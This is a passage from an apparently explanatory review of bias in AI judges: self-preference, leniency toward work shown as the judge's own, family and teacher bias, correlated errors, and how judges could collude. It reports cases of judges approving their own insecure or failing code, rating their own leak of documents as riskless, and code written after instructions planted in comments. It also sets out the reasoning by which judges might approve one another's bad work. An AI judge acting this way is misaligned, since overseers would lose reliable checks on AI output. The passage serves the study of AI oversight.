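An experimenter can also keep the names the same and change which one the judge believes is its own. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, did this with a word-association task. They gave a model 16 words, half pleasant (such as "love") and half unpleasant (such as "war"), and two names, such as GPT and Gemini. The model had to write one of the names after each word. Its score is the share of words it assigned in its own favour, so 0.5 means no preference.

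On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had self-preference scores between 0.87 and 0.98 against one another. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when it was accessed through its API, with scores of 0.51 against Claude and 0.53 against Gemini. The website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by identifying it as ChatGPT. Without them, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself. When asked which version of Claude it was, it usually answered Claude 2.0.

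Lehr and colleagues could give a model a true or false identity in a single line of instructions. One of the false identities was Kingo, a fictional model supposedly trained by a company called Ramp AI.

| Model and comparison | Score when told its true identity | Score when told it is the other model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o against Kingo | 0.92 | 0.00 |
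| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Kingo | 0.92 | 0.06 |

A score near zero means that the model gave almost all the pleasant words to its assigned identity and the unpleasant ones to its real name. Reputation can't explain the preference for Kingo, because Kingo has none. Mentioning a name doesn't explain the results either, because telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT. Four open-weight models showed similar effects. Three reversed their preference under a false identity, and the preference of the fourth, DeepSeek v3.2, fell from 0.96 to 0.61.

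Lehr and colleagues conclude that models associate "self" with "good", and that assigning a model an identity ties this association to a particular name. The main alternative explanation is role-play, since a model told that it is Kingo may answer as Kingo's spokesman would. The team tried to rule this out by telling models to be neutral and unbiased, which barely changed the results, but a model playing a part could ignore that instruction. The models also paired pleasant words with "me" and "myself" when they had no assigned identity, though they could have learned that pairing from human writing. In the Kingo test, the assigned identity was also one of the few things the model could use to choose between the names.

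Word association is also very different from judging, so the team asked the models for ratings on a 7-point scale. The models rated a job applicant who praised one AI model and dismissed another, and a security product and a hospital chatbot that each used one of the models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave the higher rating to the option linked to their assigned identity. Most differences were small, and the largest, for the hospital chatbot, was about 0.55 points. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the security product 5.74 if it ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 5.60 and 5.88 respectively.

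None of these tasks involved the model's own writing, but they are relevant to AI judges because a judge's instructions may identify which model it is while the prompt names the models it has to compare. Newer judges may not need to be told which model they are. Lehr and colleagues also questioned four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Without any instructions, these models identified their own model family in 314 of 320 trials.

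### Work in the judge's own turn

A judge can tell from the layout of a conversation that the work is its own, even without a label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models (by their count) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate code and actions in three formats. In the baseline, the item appears in the user's first message of a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears as the judge's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the item and rates it within one reply. A coding agent that reviews its own changes before finishing a task is working in one of the last two formats.

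One experiment had GPT-5 rate its own repairs to real software, which the team could check by running the software's tests. When GPT-5 rated the repairs in a new conversation, it gave a randomly chosen working repair a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, mainly because GPT-5 gave failing repairs higher ratings.

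Khullar and colleagues also tested security by planting instructions to write insecure code in the comments of software files, keeping only the cases in which the model complied. In one setting, judges were five times as likely to approve such code when the layout presented it as their own. The largest swings in ratings came in a simulated office where the model could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length did not consistently reduce its leniency towards insecure code.

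Telling the judge who wrote the work had much less effect. The team presented insecure code in a new conversation and attributed it to the judge, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings usually differed by no more than 0.5 points across these conditions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues conclude that explicit labels do not reliably cause the bias. The size of this effect is compatible with the story-selection study, even though the two findings seem to conflict. That study's shift of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Judges may also rely less on labels with code, where they can look for actual faults, than with stories.

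Guey and Bougault, by contrast, found that a model that wrote a draft resisted corrections to it no more than other models did, even in the same conversation. But a change in leniency is easier to detect in Khullar and colleagues' study, because it compares each model with itself instead of with other models.

### Why fresh work gets the most leniency

Khullar and colleagues also had judges rate code by other models, both in a new conversation and as if it were the judge's own earlier reply. Presenting code as the judge's earlier reply raised ratings most when the judge had actually written it, and often had no effect when another model had. The wording of the request therefore can't be the whole explanation, because if a follow-up question simply made judges more lenient, it should have raised ratings for all the code.

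Repeated mistakes can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-5 gave many of its failing repairs low ratings in a new conversation, so it could detect that something was wrong with them.

When the work appears in the judge's own turn, the judge may recognise it more easily, or may be less likely to question it because the text is so predictable. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made, but do not identify the mechanism.

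Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, and these tests can miss the bias. Suppose a developer places stored faulty code from such a set in the judge's own turn, and the judge rates it 3 out of 10. The developer decides to block anything rated below 5. In use, the judge rates faulty code that it has just written, and the bias raises the rating from 3 to 6, so the code passes.

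In the software repair example, Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's working and failing repairs 99% of the time, even when the layout presented them as Claude's own. GPT-5 did so only 89% to 92% of the time with the same layouts. These figures come from different judges, so they don't isolate the effect of authorship, but the wider comparison across models shows the same pattern.

Tests on stored examples can sometimes reveal the bias. Khullar and colleagues used 200 computer-use scenarios, many involving phishing emails, in which none of the judges had produced the actions. Some judges still rated an action as less risky when it was presented as their own. With stored essays, three of the ten models ranked in the paper were more lenient when an essay was presented as their own, and seven were harsher, by as much as 2.4 points. A developer who tested only on such essays might conclude that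 most judges grade their own work too harshly.

These experiments used short, simple tasks. Khullar and colleagues do not know how large the effect would be in a long agent session, where the model's earlier work may be many steps back or appear only in a summary.

### Judges without a label

Label experiments show that information about authorship can change a verdict. They do not show that a judge works out the author when nobody tells it. If it did, and treated its own guess like a label, the effect on its scores would be roughly

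gap = label effect × (share of its own work it claims − share of other work it claims).

With a label effect of 0.43 points, a judge that would claim to have written 60% of its own work and 30% of other work would favour itself by 0.43 × (0.60 − 0.30), or about 0.13 points on the 7-point scale. A judge that could not recognise its own work would show no such effect. The real figure could be lower than 0.13, because a judge may not consider authorship unless the prompt mentions it.

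The results for the unlabelled story selections are consistent with little or no effect, but the team did not ask the judges whether they recognised their own selections. The judges may not have recognised them, or may have recognised them and given this no weight.

Authorship is therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps in unlabelled tests, such as GPT-5's on code, unless many of those verdicts were close enough for a small shift to change them. But when an agent reviews code in the same conversation where it wrote it, removing every name from the prompt would not hide the author, because the layout shows whose work it is.

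## Do judges also favour related models and AI text in general?

Judges favour related models, usually by a few percentage points. They also choose AI text over human text more often than people do, and for product descriptions the difference is very large. Developers can prevent a model from favouring its own text by having a different model judge it, but this helps less if the new judge is related to the models it assesses or if all judges share the same preferences.

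### A regression with a term for family

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models respond to 596 prompts, about a third of which asked for news summaries. The same nine models then scored all 5,364 responses on six qualities, including helpfulness and factual correctness. Three trained people also scored each response. The team describes a judge's score roughly as

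judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + error.

Leniency is how generously the judge scores in general, and β is how closely its scores follow the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the response and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-bias. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, so λ measures family-bias. The full version also adjusts for which of the six qualities the judge is scoring.

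Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, λ is 0.10 and the other terms are zero. If people score three responses at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's response, 0.50 to a family member's and 0.65 to its own.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses higher than the human scores would predict. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own responses, mainly on faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Since the older Claude models showed this family-bias but little self-bias, family-bias is not just a weaker form of self-bias.

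These effects are small in absolute terms, but most of the average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. When scores are that close, a bias of about 0.02 can change which model ranks higher.

The regression has no term for how much AI judges in general like a model's writing. If every AI judge liked GPT-4o's style more than people do, the human scores would not reflect this, and the formula would count the GPT judges' share of that preference as self-bias or family-bias. In a check that addresses this, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with average scores from AI judges in an unrelated family, and the GPT and Claude judges still favoured their own families. The check also helps with another weakness, the frequent disagreement among the human raters (their agreement coefficient averaged 0.28).

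### Comparing different judges on the same model

A more direct approach is to hold the candidate fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* does this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Four judges, one from each family, compared the four families' responses to 194 prompts. They saw each of the six possible pairs in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own text.

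The team averages the results from the two orders, so a response that wins both gets 1 point and a response that wins only one gets 0.5. A judge's support for a family is that family's average score over all its pairs. Because the two scores in each pair add up to 1, a judge's average support for the four families is always 0.5.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the other three families 0.460 on average. This gap of 0.160 overstates the judge's bias, because the panel also rated Qwen's responses the best. Judges from the other families gave Qwen 0.544, so the Qwen judge gave it only 0.076 more than they did.

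The Yi judge also raised its own family's support by 0.076, giving Yi 0.497 where the other judges gave it 0.421. Yi's weak responses hid this bias, because they left Yi with about the same support from the Yi judge as the other families, which got 0.501. The table gives the same calculation for all four families.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Gap within the judge | Support from the other judges | Lift |
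|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The algebra shows where the error comes from. Write a judge's support for a family as 0.5 + b + g, where b is the family's general strength and g is the extra support from that particular judge. For a judge and its own family,

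gap within the judge = 4/3 × (b + g)

lift = 4/3 × g.

For Qwen, the candidates' strength contributes 0.084 to the gap of 0.160. For Yi, it contributes −0.080, which almost exactly cancels the lift. Across the four families, the gap within the judge correlates so strongly with the candidates' strength (0.95) that it is a poor measure of bias.

The average lift is 6.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this comes from the other judges, which support a family less when they favour their own. A judge supports its own family by about 5 points more than the average of all four judges.

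Two human annotators also compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Including those 266 verdicts in the analysis did not reduce the family effect, so differences in quality that people can see are unlikely to explain it. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, since the average lift falls to 3.7 points when Qwen is removed from the judges.

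*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that Philipp and colleagues (2026) found lifts of similar size in a study of medical responses. With physicians as the standard, the lifts were 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models.

### Likelihood, order and the choice of panel

Judges may favour responses from their own model families because the text is familiar, as the perplexity hypothesis would predict. *Who Judges Matters* examined the first 400 characters of each response and found that judges could predict text from their own families much more easily. They gave its tokens a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for tokens in other responses.

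They then added likelihood to a regression that already accounted for quality, style and length. The family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. The estimated increase in a response's odds of winning from sharing a family with the judge fell from about 35% to about 12%.

The team warns against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of regression, adding a predictor can change a coefficient even if the predictor is not part of the causal chain. Familiarity and preference could also share a cause. Two models that learned from similar data might write in a similar way and value the same things, so each would find the other's text easier to predict even if predictability did not affect its verdict. Or a judge may find good text easier to predict. A proper test would change how predictable a response is while keeping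 its quality the same.

Order affected the verdicts far more than family did. When the responses swapped places, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Random error alone cannot easily explain rates above 50%. If a judge picks the response it prefers with probability p each time, independently, its two verdicts differ with probability

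2p(1 − p),

which is at most one half. Gemma's rate is what one would expect from a judge that picks the first response about 88% of the time and ignores the content.

Averaging the two orders stops this habit from looking like family preference, but it also hides some real preference. If a judge's verdict reverses when the order is swapped, the pair counts as a tie, even if the judge leaned towards its family. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. This probably overestimates the lift across all pairs, because judges may be more consistent when their preference is strong, and because Qwen supplies many more of these pairs than Gemma.

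The choice of judges can also change who wins. The team compared a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. The result (a win or a tie) changed in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these changes are due to family preference, because judges also differ in accuracy and in how much the order of the responses affects them. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, probably largely because Gemma often picked whichever response came first.

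### Judging one's own students

Models can also be related through training. Developers often train a model, the student, on text written by a stronger model, the teacher. If the teacher later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, give this effect its name. (They are a different team from the one behind AwarenessBench.)

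They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of responses, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. These students all started as base models, so they had not learned an assistant's style from another model. The three teacher models then compared the students' answers in pairs on two benchmarks of open-ended questions.

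For each student, the team calculates

excess = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average is over the two teachers in the comparison. The preference leakage score is the mean excess of the two students. If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, the average is 50%, so each excess is 10/50 and the score is 20%.

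The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% with Mistral and 21.9% with Qwen. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, at −0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen.

A high score shows that the two teachers disagree in the expected direction, but one biased teacher could cause the whole disagreement while the other judges fairly. Every high score here involves Gemini, so Gemini may be the only judge that clearly favours its own student. GPT-4o and Llama may also have such similar preferences that neither favours its own student over the other's.

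Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's student wrote the data, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The judge's student wrote the data, for new prompts | 22.3% |
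| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The judges favoured their students' students almost as much as they favoured their students. A developer could therefore train a model on text from an apparently independent source and unknowingly give it an advantage with one judge, because the source had itself learned from that judge. The scores within a family are lower, as in the other studies. The lowest may be partly due to the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, because weak judges give noisier verdicts, which pull the score towards zero.

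Most of the effect seems to come from copying the teacher's writing. When the teachers only chose the better of two existing responses and the students learned from those choices, the score fell to 5.2%. When an untrained student's prompt included four of the teacher's responses as examples, the score was −2.7%. The score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and the team found no safe threshold.

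The judges could not reliably recognise their students. Their accuracy was between 41% and 53% when shown one text and between 30% and 52% when shown two. Yet a small classifier trained to identify a student's teacher from a response chose correctly among three teachers 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' text therefore contains clear traces of their teachers, which may affect a judge's verdict even when the judge cannot recognise the student.

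Style and formatting carry some of these traces. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove their style but keep their meaning. This lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing only the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes lowered the score from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The rest could come from the content of the students' responses, such as which points they include, or from style that the rewriting missed.

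Public rankings provide much weaker evidence. Vicuna is a family of early open models trained partly on conversations with ChatGPT. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, than on a ranking based on human votes. But with only three models, many other differences between the two rankings could explain the gap.

### Models that make the same mistakes

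Models can resemble each other without any known connection. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measure this resemblance by how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so the team subtracts the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy.

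For multiple-choice questions with n options,

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The first part of the expected agreement covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to pick the same wrong option. To find the observed agreement on a question, the team multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. It then averages the result over all questions.

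Suppose two models are always certain of their answers, each is right on 80% of four-option questions, and they agree on 75% of all questions. The expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The similarity is then (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues then compared these scores with the verdicts of nine judges on 39 models. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The team calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key.

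All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Some of the higher marks are deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

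Shared beliefs could explain this favour without any preference for a writing style. The judges had no answer key, and a judge can share a belief with another company's model, just as Mahbub and Feng found that a judge can share the belief behind its own earlier answer.

The evidence is correlational, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions only roughly measures the quality of the written answers. Showing that similarity causes the higher marks would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and Goel and colleagues know of no good way to do this.

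They also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. They sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued in newer models, a judge from another company is less independent than it seems, which also weakens a panel of judges.

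### AI text against human text

The broadest form of favour would be a preference for AI text in general, whichever model wrote it. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. People had already described each item in an online shop's product text, the paper's abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote new descriptions of the same items. The same models then chose between a human and an AI description of each item, with each pair presented in both orders.

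The prompts asked which product, paper or film to choose, not which text was better written. Both descriptions were of the same item, so a judge that consistently prefers one kind of text gives the writing more weight than it seems to deserve. But the AI descriptions may be better. To check, the team had 13 research assistants make the same choices without knowing who had written the texts. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI description.

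| Item | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

People usually preferred product descriptions written by humans, while models usually preferred those written by AI. The gap was much smaller for papers and films, and it disappeared for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

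The human figures are less comparable with the models' than they appear, because people could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. An earlier version of *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) counts the no-preference replies in the total, which lowers the human percentages. Without them, people's preference for GPT-4's abstracts rises from 60% to 65%, and for GPT-3.5's from 46% to 53%. For products, excluding them adds only 2 to 5 points, so a large gap between people and models remains.

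That earlier version called the evidence of bias clear for products and inconclusive for papers. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts. It may be reasonable to infer something about a paper from how its abstract reads, but the style of an advertisement is weaker evidence about the product.

Poor human writing probably doesn't explain the product result, since the research assistants preferred the human texts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, and that researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. Still, only six assistants judged each kind of item, and they were not real customers. Models could also be noticing useful information that people overlook, although Laurito and colleagues think it more likely that AI prose creates a favourable impression of whatever it describes.

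### A shared taste, or a preference for one's own prose?

The models in this experiment might have favoured AI text in general, or mainly their own. Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can distinguish the two. Żatuchin recovered 21,828 valid choices from the public records and described how often model j chose model i's text over the human text as

share = average + appeal of i's text + j's taste for AI text + own-model premium + error.

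The premium applies only when a model judges its own text. Like the correction in the four-family study, it compares a model's choice with what other models would do with the same text. Models chose their own product descriptions over the human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three categories it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so the data do not show that it differs from zero.

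To check how easily chance could produce such a premium, Żatuchin reassigned the texts' authorship among the models in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large as the real one in 17 of them. Only 4 of the 15 sets of descriptions were favoured most by the model that wrote them.

By contrast, all five models preferred AI text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The models therefore seem to prefer much the same kind of writing, whether or not it is their own.

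A small premium could still exist. The data had a 97% chance of revealing a 5-point premium, but they provide little evidence about premiums smaller than about 4 points. The models are also old, and GPT-3.5 often failed to make a valid choice between film summaries. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question is relevant to its business, although anyone can repeat his calculations from the public records.

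The same method does find a large own-model premium in another dataset. Tan and colleagues (2024) gave four models a question with two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the premium was 14.8 points, but the four models came from two families, two from each, and passages by the other model in the family gained almost as much. A model's passage usually contains the answer that the model would give anyway, so the model may choose the passage because of that match. In the experiment with products, papers and films, both descriptions were of the same item, so there was less room for such a match to affect the choice.

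This difference may also explain why the four-family study found a clear family lift while the re-analysis found no own-model premium. Responses to open-ended prompts differ in content as well as style, so a judge can agree more with its family's responses. The re-analysis also does not rule out an own-model premium as large as Llama's family lift of 3.4 points, which lies within the 95% interval for that premium.

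A general preference for AI text matters when AI work competes with human work, as when an assistant chooses between two sellers and only one has used a model to write the advertisement. It has little effect when a judge compares two models' answers, because both benefit from it. A preference for related models does matter in that comparison, but the usual precaution of choosing a judge from another family should remove at least part of it.

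## How could self-preference turn into collusion among AI judges?

Self-preference would turn into collusion if judges identified one another's work, approved bad work because of who wrote it, and did so expecting the same treatment. Judges make many of the same mistakes, and information about the author can change a verdict. There is little evidence so far that judges favour one another because they expect something in return.

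### How many opinions a panel is worth

Correlated leniency needs no recognition and no aim, only shared errors. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much these weaken a panel. Let n be the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err together. Correlation makes the variance of the panel's average error 1 + (n − 1)r times as large as it would be for independent judges. Dividing n by this factor gives

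effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as about 1.67 independent judges. As the number of judges grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/r, so a panel with this correlation never counts as more than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes and limits the total to about 2.6, however many judges are added. Groups of five of these judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average.

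All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B, alone. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Hard items could cause such a correlation, because every judge does worse on them. Kohli tested this by simulating judges that voted independently. The simulated judges made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, and made more of them on items that divided the human raters. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items more finely. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find hard, and it also makes the correct answer doubtful.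 If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, judges that all choose the second label count as making the same error, although that label may be reasonable.

Newer and more accurate judges do not seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Five small open models, each used with two kinds of prompt, gave ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

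For two judges that are each wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

When p is 8% and r is 0.56, both judges are wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. When the first judge makes a mistake, the second makes it too about 60% of the time, so a second opinion catches fewer than half of the first judge's mistakes.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, since frontier judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open one was only 0.07.

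However, the effective number does not measure how often a majority will be right. Adding the five open models to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83, yet the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues also show that majority votes can get worse even as average correlation falls, if a few judges share a serious weakness. The most relevant figure for oversight would be the correlation between judges' errors in passing bad work, which neither study isolates.

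Judges can also become dependent on one another because of how an operator runs the panel. If they see one another's opinions, they may converge even if their original errors differ. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures a related effect by comparing each judge's blind rating of an answer with its rating of the same answer after seeing peer context.

### What recognition adds

Shared errors can help any author, while favour for a particular author requires evidence of who that author is. Suppose a judge recognises its own work at rate t and wrongly claims other work at rate f. It passes bad work at rate a when it thinks the work is its own, and at rate b otherwise. Then

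pass rate for its own bad work = ta + (1 − t)b

pass rate for other bad work = fa + (1 − f)b

extra pass rate = (t − f)(a − b).

This model is illustrative, and nobody has measured all four rates on the same judge. Suppose a judge attributes to itself 60% of its own bad work (t = 0.6) and 40% of other bad work (f = 0.4). It passes 90% of the bad work it attributes to itself (a = 0.9) and 30% of the rest (b = 0.3). The judge then passes 66% of its own bad work and 54% of other bad work, a difference of 12 percentage points. The difference would be zero if the judge gave authorship no weight, even if it recognised its own work perfectly.

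Recognition by style probably keeps t − f small for many judges. GPT-5 and several other models in the study by Bai and colleagues almost never claimed any text as their own, so both rates would be close to zero. But a judge doesn't need to recognise style if the prompt names the author. A model's name in a file header or a code change's record could push t towards 1 and f towards 0, which would make the difference in the example 0.6, five times as large. The layout of a conversation can have the same effect. Khullar and colleagues found large increases in leniency when code appeared as the judge's own earlier reply.

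Recognition could also make a panel's errors more alike. Suppose three copies of a model review a bad patch that the model wrote. They read the same text, so assume that they all make the same guess about its author but otherwise judge independently. All three then pass the patch with probability

t × a³ + (1 − t) × b³,

which is about 45%. If each copy guessed the author separately, the figure would be 29%, and if all three thought a stranger had written it, 3%. A stranger's patch also benefits when the copies mistake it for their own, and gets past all three 31% of the time. The shared guess about authorship thus does more to weaken the panel than the 14-point advantage that the copies' own patch has over a stranger's.

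None of this is yet coordination, because the judge's leniency does not depend on what any other judge does.

### Why a judge might expect the same in return

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) collects the conditions that economists have identified for collusion among firms. Collusion is easier when the group is small, its members deal with each other repeatedly, and each can see what the others do. The members need a clear gain from it, a way to detect anyone who breaks the arrangement, and a credible way to punish them. Barriers to newcomers and weak outside monitoring also help.

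For AI judges, repeated dealings could work as follows. Two models review each other's work in every round. Passing the other's bad work costs a model c, which might be the expected penalty if someone notices, and having its own bad work passed is worth g. In a single encounter, a model gains nothing by passing the other's work, because this doesn't change how the other judges its own. Now let p be the chance of another round, and suppose that each model stops helping for good once the other refuses. Refusing saves c now but gives up later gains worth p(g − c)/(1 − p) on average. Helping therefore pays if

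p × g > c.

If g is four times c, the models need more than a one-in-four chance of meeting again. They must also remember earlier rounds and see each other's verdicts. A judge that assesses one answer in a new conversation has neither kind of information. Regulators sometimes remove such information from markets on purpose. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container-shipping companies stop announcing the prices they intended to charge.

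Copies of one model might not need repeated dealings. A judge could reason that a copy has the same weights and faces the same choice, so the copy will probably decide as it does. If it passes the copy's work, it can then expect the copy to pass its own. The favour is worthwhile by this reasoning if

(q₁ − q₀) × g > c,

where q₁ is the chance that the copy passes the judge's work if the judge passes the copy's, and q₀ is the chance if the judge refuses. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to act. Evidential decision theory accepts it, because the judge's choice is evidence about the copy's choice. Causal decision theory rejects it, because the judge's choice does not cause the copy to do anything.

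The premise that copies decide alike has some support. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites Aharon and colleagues (2026), who found that models of the same family converge on the same choice more often when they cannot communicate. But two copies that always reject bad work also decide alike, and q₁ and q₀ are then both zero, so the argument gives neither copy a reason to be lenient. The two may also face different choices, since one has a specification to follow and the other has a patch to check. Judges also sometimes change their verdict on an identical prompt. Finally, a judge that prioritizes accuracy above all would reason that both copies should reject bad work.

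A judge's expectations about the other judge would matter less if the two shared a goal. If a judge's goal is to get a certain model deployed, each favourable verdict helps, whether or not that model ever judges it favourably in return. Several judges with this goal could all be lenient without an agreement. Similar models might also anticipate each other's standards. Panickssery and colleagues warn that a generator could ignore a similar model's feedback and optimize directly for the flawed version of the task that both have learned.

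The main objection is that a current judge may have no stake in the result. It typically gives its verdict in one call, keeps no memory and receives nothing if another judge approves its work. In the formulas above, g is then zero, so a judge never benefits from helping another. The objection is strong against the idea that ordinary judges calculate such returns today. It is weaker for agents that work together for a long time and receive scores, or for models whose training rewarded mutual approval. Training could make a model habitually lenient towards its peers, and the habit would persist in later work even if the model no longer gained from it.

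### A game of mutual approval

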